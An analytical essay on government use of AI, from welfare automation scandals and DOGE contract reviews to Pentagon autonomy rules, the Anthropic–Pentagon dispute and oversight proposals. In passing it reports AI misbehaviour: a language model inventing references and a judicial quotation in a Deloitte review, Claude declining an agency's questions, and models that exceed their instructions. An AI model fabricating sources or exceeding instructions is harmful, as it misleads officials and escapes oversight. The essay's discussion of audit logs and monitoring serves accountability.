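Governments have begun to use language models for work that requires more judgement than matching income records. In 2025 the American government's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, used one to decide which contracts the Department of Veterans Affairs could do without. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the code and found it gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The model marked more than 2,000 contracts as dispensable and valued some that were worth a few thousand dollars at US$34 million. Veterans Affairs said its staff reviewed the choices, but it had cancelled at least two dozen of the listed contracts by the time ProPublica published its report.

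The same team built a tool to find federal regulations that the law did not require. According to the *Washington Post*, the tool assessed more than 1,000 sections of housing regulations in under two weeks, and an employee said it misread the law several times. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation planned to have Google's Gemini write draft regulations. The department's top lawyer reportedly told staff that the rules did not need to be perfect, only "good enough". The department regulates aircraft and gas pipelines, where a missing clause could kill people years later. No death has yet been publicly linked to an AI-written regulation.

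Australia had more trouble with automated welfare decisions after Robodebt. From April 2022 the law required officials to consider a jobseeker's circumstances before cancelling payments for missed obligations, but the system went on cancelling them without that step. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2025 that this had happened to 964 people. The government also paid Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the same penalty system. An academic, not the department, noticed that the review contained invented references and a made-up quotation from a judgment in the Robodebt litigation. Deloitte had used a language model for part of the report and refunded some of the fee.

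In 2025 the British tax authority stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records suggested that they had left the country for good, but thousands had not. The records missed some return journeys, and officials had dropped a payroll check that they had used in a trial. The errors again came from data matching, which did not require AI. The press found the problem within months and the authority apologised, so officials corrected it far sooner than in the three older cases.

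Some uses have gone well. British officials tested a tool called Consult on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, and it sorted them into much the same themes as human readers did. Officials could check this result because people had sorted the responses separately. If the tool becomes routine and nobody reads the responses, officials will no longer be able to make that comparison.

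### From a scandal to a catastrophe

Robodebt contributed to deaths, and the 2026 settlement covers people who became mentally ill after losing someone to such a death. None of the three cases came near the scale of a major war or ended a country's self-government. Most of the money was recoverable, the agencies affected one part of people's lives, and the victims could eventually take their cases to a judge or a journalist.

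The same kind of error could kill many more people if it affected something they needed every day. Suppose that after an attack on the electricity grid, a government uses one automated system to ration food, fuel and medicine for 10 million people, and a faulty rule wrongly cuts off 2 per cent of them, or 200,000 people. If 500 trained caseworkers can each correct eight cases a day, clearing the errors would take 50 days. If earlier cuts have left only 50 caseworkers, it would take 500 days. Waiting 50 days for a refund may cause some hardship, but someone who needs insulin may die within a week or two without it.

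A crisis would also make such errors harder to discover. Courts might close, newspapers might lose electricity, and officials might dismiss complaints as panic or enemy propaganda. If the system identified people by a digital record, someone it had wrongly marked as dead might be unable to log in to appeal. This scenario is hypothetical, and no country is known to run emergency rationing this way.

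A government would need staff who could take over if the automated system failed, but skills fade when people stop using them. The clearest recent evidence is a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. After the tool arrived, the doctors found a growth in 22 per cent of examinations done without AI, down from 28 per cent before. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the fall. Administrative skill could disappear more completely, because an agency may not keep the officers who used to make the decisions. It would then lose the people who knew when the written rules produced an absurd result.

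An agency can protect itself with fairly little extra work by having staff decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's answer. Automation bias would make them more likely to accept the answer if they saw it first. If staff decided 1,000 of 100,000 cases without seeing the answer, they would keep some practice and would detect an error rate like Michigan's within weeks.

### Gradual disempowerment

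*Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that a government might stay competent and still lose its reasons to serve the public. In their view, states look after their people partly because they need their taxes, labour and cooperation. If AI reduced that need, people would have less power to make governments listen.

Unlike a deliberate seizure of power, this could happen without anyone planning it. Each ministry or company could replace staff because AI was cheaper, and those that held back might lose ground to rivals. This could happen even if the AI systems were obedient and worked as intended. Kulveit and his co-authors expect changes in the economy, culture and the state to reinforce one another. For instance, companies with few human workers would lobby for rules that suited them, while citizens with less money would have less influence on politics.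 They argue that the loss of human influence could become permanent and amount to an existential catastrophe.

Workers' bargaining power might shrink if the state depends less on their taxes. If a state gets 80 per cent of its revenue from workers and half of them refuse to pay, it loses 40 per cent of its income. If workers supply only 10 per cent, the same protest reduces its income by 5 per cent. The United States is still close to the first case, since individual income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of federal revenue.

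One reply is that people's political power does not depend only on their economic usefulness. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Norway has remained a democracy with generous public services despite its large oil revenues. These examples show that strong institutions can survive when a state needs some of its people less, but not what happens when it needs hardly any of them, since Norway still relies on its citizens to work, teach and staff its army. The original argument also assumes that AI will replace most human labour, including the work of governing, and nobody knows whether or how soon that will happen.

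The three benefit scandals give the critics better evidence. The victims had little money or influence, but courts, elections and the press corrected the systems. In Australia, Labor promised a royal commission, won the 2022 election and set one up within months. Elections had a less clear effect in the Netherlands, where Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again two months after his government resigned.

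Those corrections were slow and depended on individuals who persisted. Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the ombudsman, the tribunal and two other oversight bodies had done nothing effective to stop Robodebt. It recommended that agencies publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and that the government consider a body to audit them. Terry Carney, a former tribunal member whose criticism helped prompt the 2018 legal advice, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural causes.

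"Gradual Disempowerment" (Kulveit et al.) could be right to worry about the future even though these corrections worked. Each one required officials to obey a court or fear an election, and required people outside the agency who could work out what the system had done. A state that automated its courts and auditors as well as its benefit offices would formally keep the same institutions, but a model very similar to the one that made a wrong decision might review the appeal.

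## Who can limit the state's use of AI, and do the limits hold?

A limit on military or intelligence uses of AI protects people only if somebody would learn of a breach and could stop it in time. Victims of Robodebt knew something had gone wrong because a demand for money arrived in the post. But governments keep most military and intelligence uses secret, so officials could break the rules for years without any outsider noticing. Most American limits meet neither condition well. The executive branch wrote many of them and can withdraw them, and outsiders who might object usually can't see what the systems do.

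### The Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that governments have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. The Pentagon therefore uses its own definition, which calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

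American officials have explained that "appropriate" in this phrase is flexible and that judgement does not mean manual control. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of ship to attack may have exercised enough judgement, even if the missile then selects the ship. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, and it bans no category of weapon. It mainly requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development starts and again before the forces use them. Supervised systems that defend ships and bases against sudden attack are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need.

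The directive covers weapons, so it generally doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets, such as Maven. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain as a weapon system, which could bring such software under the directive. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that tighter definitions alone would be enough.

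President Trump's June memorandum on AI in national security gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to update the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons, and ordered a review every year after that. No new version is publicly known, so the 2023 text is probably still in force. The officials who review weapons under the directive are best placed to notice a breach. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, so outsiders cannot tell how often a weapon fails a review or never gets a required one.

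The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, gave a rare outside view of the Pentagon's AI projects in October. It surveyed one official from each of ten AI weapon or tool projects, out of more than 300, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The GAO compared their work with six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 Pentagon memo. Four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system after deployment, when most breaches would come to light.

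Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But the Pentagon's office for responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February, and the GAO thought the office was unlikely to fill the rest.

Some internal rules are firmer. Since 8 September, the Pentagon has required a person to review and approve any AI-written change to code that affects safety or security, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record which models they used, so an investigator could later check whether they followed the rule.

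### The 2024 framework and its replacement

President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), signed in October 2024, came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and set conditions on others. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights. They needed rigorous testing and trained oversight to use it to estimate civilian casualties before a strike, and they had to warn readers when an intelligence report they circulated was based solely on AI output.

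The rule on intelligence reports covered almost exactly what went wrong with the Chinese ship. The framework was still formally in force that spring, but the report apparently lacked the required warning. A lawyer might argue that the report was not based "solely" on AI, because the chatbot had also used real intercepts. Either way, the ban did not prevent the mistake, because readers who don't know that AI wrote a report can't object to a missing warning.

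The White House's June memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), rescinded NSM-25 and its guidance. It gave officials 90 days to write a new policy for governing AI in national security systems, along with a classified annex. It also requires testing and bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech or for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance ban adds little to existing law, since it permits any surveillance the law allows.

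Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. The privacy organisation EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. Supporters can answer that the memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for protecting those liberties, which is clearer than spreading the duty across committees. But it does not say how anyone outside the executive branch would find out if those officials failed.

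The Department of Homeland Security's chief AI officer can now waive any requirement of the department's AI policy, including its list of prohibited uses, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Waivers must comply with the law and government-wide policy, and the officer must document the reasons for them.

### What Anthropic refused

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always barred the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. At first the Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem. It gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

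That autumn Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI enabled forms of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts.

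Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage military systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

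Amodei publicly refused the department's terms on 26 February. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but that Anthropic could not in good conscience accept them. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply-chain designation and barred military contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the contract wording.

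In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during an operation and had asked for an approval role in operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. That would be a serious flaw in an emergency, when a commander might be unable to reach anyone at the company. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

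The court also found it undisputed that once a model was in use, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or switch it off. This undermined Michael's fear of sabotage, but it also shows how weak Anthropic's limits were. If an official had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company could not have detected or stopped it, and would have had to learn of the breach from an insider or a journalist.

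### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different laws against it. The courts considered largely the same facts but disagreed even about why the Pentagon had acted. The table draws on the California order and on Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

| | District court, California, 27 August | Appeals court, Washington, 25 September |
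|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person, even without hostile intent |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Effect of skipped procedures | Harmful to Anthropic | Harmless |
| Outcome | Anthropic won most of its claims | Anthropic lost, 2–1 |

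The Washington majority thought it reasonable to fear that Claude might not cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), it relied on two incidents. In one, researchers at a government agency put questions to Claude that it would not answer. In the other, Anthropic objected that an operation under consideration would break its terms. The California court had looked at what appear to be the same incidents and found them minor. In the first, a health agency was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The second rested on a remark by an unnamed executive, and Amodei had confirmed that the company had no objection.

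By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate a deployed model. The majority thought it was enough that the company trained Claude and could in theory send updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That reasoning could apply to almost any AI developer, so other suppliers have reason to worry about turning down a contract term. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent, which nobody had shown.

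For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its contracts, but the California injunction still blocks the wider ban on doing business with Anthropic. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because, since 2018, the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

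Both cases concerned how the government may treat a company that refuses to help it use AI for autonomous killing or mass surveillance. Neither court was asked whether the Pentagon may use AI for those purposes. A person who suspected that an AI system was watching him would find it much harder to sue. In 2013 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance law because the people who brought it could not show that the government would intercept their messages.

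Courts are also reluctant to intervene during a war. The California judge blocked the ban on Anthropic within 17 days of the lawsuit, but the Washington court refused to do the same in April. It wanted to avoid "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

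### Should a supplier decide?

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and the officers under them, not company executives, are accountable for how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to a supplier of essential AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be sure the tool will work. This argument is strong in an emergency, when an acting president at an alternate site could find that a licence forbids using the only system still running.

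But it is mainly a reason to choose another supplier, and it does not justify punishing Anthropic's other customers. Nobody in the case disputed the Pentagon's right to switch, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help with the handover.

Anthropic argues that "lawful" sets a low bar. No federal statute bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's directive on them, 3000.09, is a policy that Secretary Hegseth can rewrite. Government agencies can also legally buy, without a warrant, location records gathered by phone apps. Analysts could never study all of that data, but AI could use it to build a profile of every person in a city.

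The law has a gap, but a company is a poor choice to fill it. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, and those executives might drop the limits to win a contract. Anthropic also had no way to detect a breach of its limits. Its refusal was probably most valuable as a warning, because it made public that the Pentagon wanted no limits on these uses beyond those in the law. Few people outside the negotiations would otherwise have known this.

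### The terms other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Amodei that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. xAI reportedly accepted the "all lawful uses" standard without similar conditions. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic. Its published wording allowed all lawful purposes but barred its AI from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. After criticism, OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans.

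The weapons clause depends on a policy that the Pentagon controls, although OpenAI said the contract locked in the standards that applied when it was signed. OpenAI also said it would run its models through its own cloud service, with its own safety filters and security-cleared staff. In a memo to his employees, Amodei called the safety arrangements "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a rival that had just won the contract.

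If OpenAI's filters work as described, they give the company a way to notice and block forbidden uses, which Anthropic lacked. However, the June memorandum says no company may be able to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions. A filter under a supplier's control seems unlikely to satisfy that rule. The rule has a good reason, because a supplier's mistake or a hacker inside its network could otherwise disable military systems in a crisis. But it also takes away the supplier's ability to stop misuse as it happens, and few other outsiders have that ability.

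The memorandum puts further pressure on suppliers. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, as Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) points out. An agency that needs an exception must report it to two White House aides, but the memorandum does not require the agency to tell Congress.

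### What Congress has done

Congress could write limits that no president could rescind, but so far it has mostly required the Pentagon to share information. The defence act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees within 30 days if it changes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The act for fiscal 2025 requires the Pentagon to report yearly, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. These reports could reveal a breach, but only if the Pentagon fully discloses its own conduct, and they would usually arrive long after the breach occurred.

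In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a new directive shortened testing or weakened commanders' ability to exercise judgement (Gallego, 2026). The letter could not compel an answer. A committee could issue a subpoena for one, but that normally needs the majority party's support.

Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act, introduced in March 2026, would turn limits similar to Anthropic's into law, which would answer the objection that a private company should not set them. Such limits would more usually go into the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The Senate committee's version for fiscal 2027 would instead create the Autonomous Warfare Command.

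### Agreements with companies and other states

On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers companies' internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and those commitments concern how companies develop AI, not how the government uses it. An auditor at OpenAI might learn that a model tends to exceed its instructions but would be unable to see the classified networks where the model runs.

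Security experts in the United States and China have called for limits on AI in military systems, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. After President Trump met President Xi in September, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November, Axios reported. The channel could help in a case like the mistaken report on the Chinese ship, because Washington could explain an error before Beijing responded. It would not restrict either side's use of AI, and it works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

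More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, but China and Russia have not. The endorsing states agree to test their systems, train their staff to avoid automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding and has no inspectors, so a government could ignore it without other states finding out. It may still help an officer or military lawyer who objects to an untested system, because they can cite their own government's promise.

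### Who can inspect a secret system?

Inspectors general, the watchdogs inside American agencies, have security clearances that outsiders lack and can demand documents. But the defense secretary can block an investigation by the Pentagon's inspector general on national security grounds, though he must tell Congress. Presidents can also remove inspectors general, and in January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17, including the Pentagon's. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals had broken the law but did not reinstate the officials.

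Congressional committees also hold secret hearings, but they can learn of a programme years after it starts. The CIA began its harsh interrogation of terrorism suspects in 2002 but did not brief the full Senate Intelligence Committee until September 2006. The committee published the summary of its investigation in December 2014. For the most sensitive covert operations, the president can limit notice to eight members of Congress.

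Even a court with full clearance depends on what agencies tell it. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves some American surveillance in secret. In 2011 one of its judges complained that the government had, for the third time in less than three years, admitted to substantially misrepresenting a major collection programme to the court.

AI could make independent checks easier, because software can record every request automatically. The version of Claude built for national security work already gives prompts a risk score and stores it, though Anthropic cannot see the scores. Security-cleared auditors from outside the chain of command could read such records. If one use in 1,000 broke a rule, an auditor who examined 3,000 randomly chosen uses would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one breach. The method would fail if officials could delete records or run a sensitive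 project on a system that kept none, so the auditors would need control over a copy of the logs and a complete list of systems.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a partial model for an AI oversight board. Its experts have security clearances and examine the sites where the United States builds and maintains nuclear weapons. The board publishes most of its recommendations, and the energy secretary must respond to them, but it cannot order a site to close. An AI board might need the power to suspend a system, at least for uses inside the country, where a delay is less likely to lead to deaths in battle.

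No auditor could intervene in a strike that takes minutes. Only the officers and operators involved could stop it, and they need a protected way to refuse and to report what they saw. In a continuity emergency, the inspector general and the committee chairs might be dead or out of reach. Planners could make sure that orders of succession cover these overseers, and that at least one successor works far from Washington with access to the logs.
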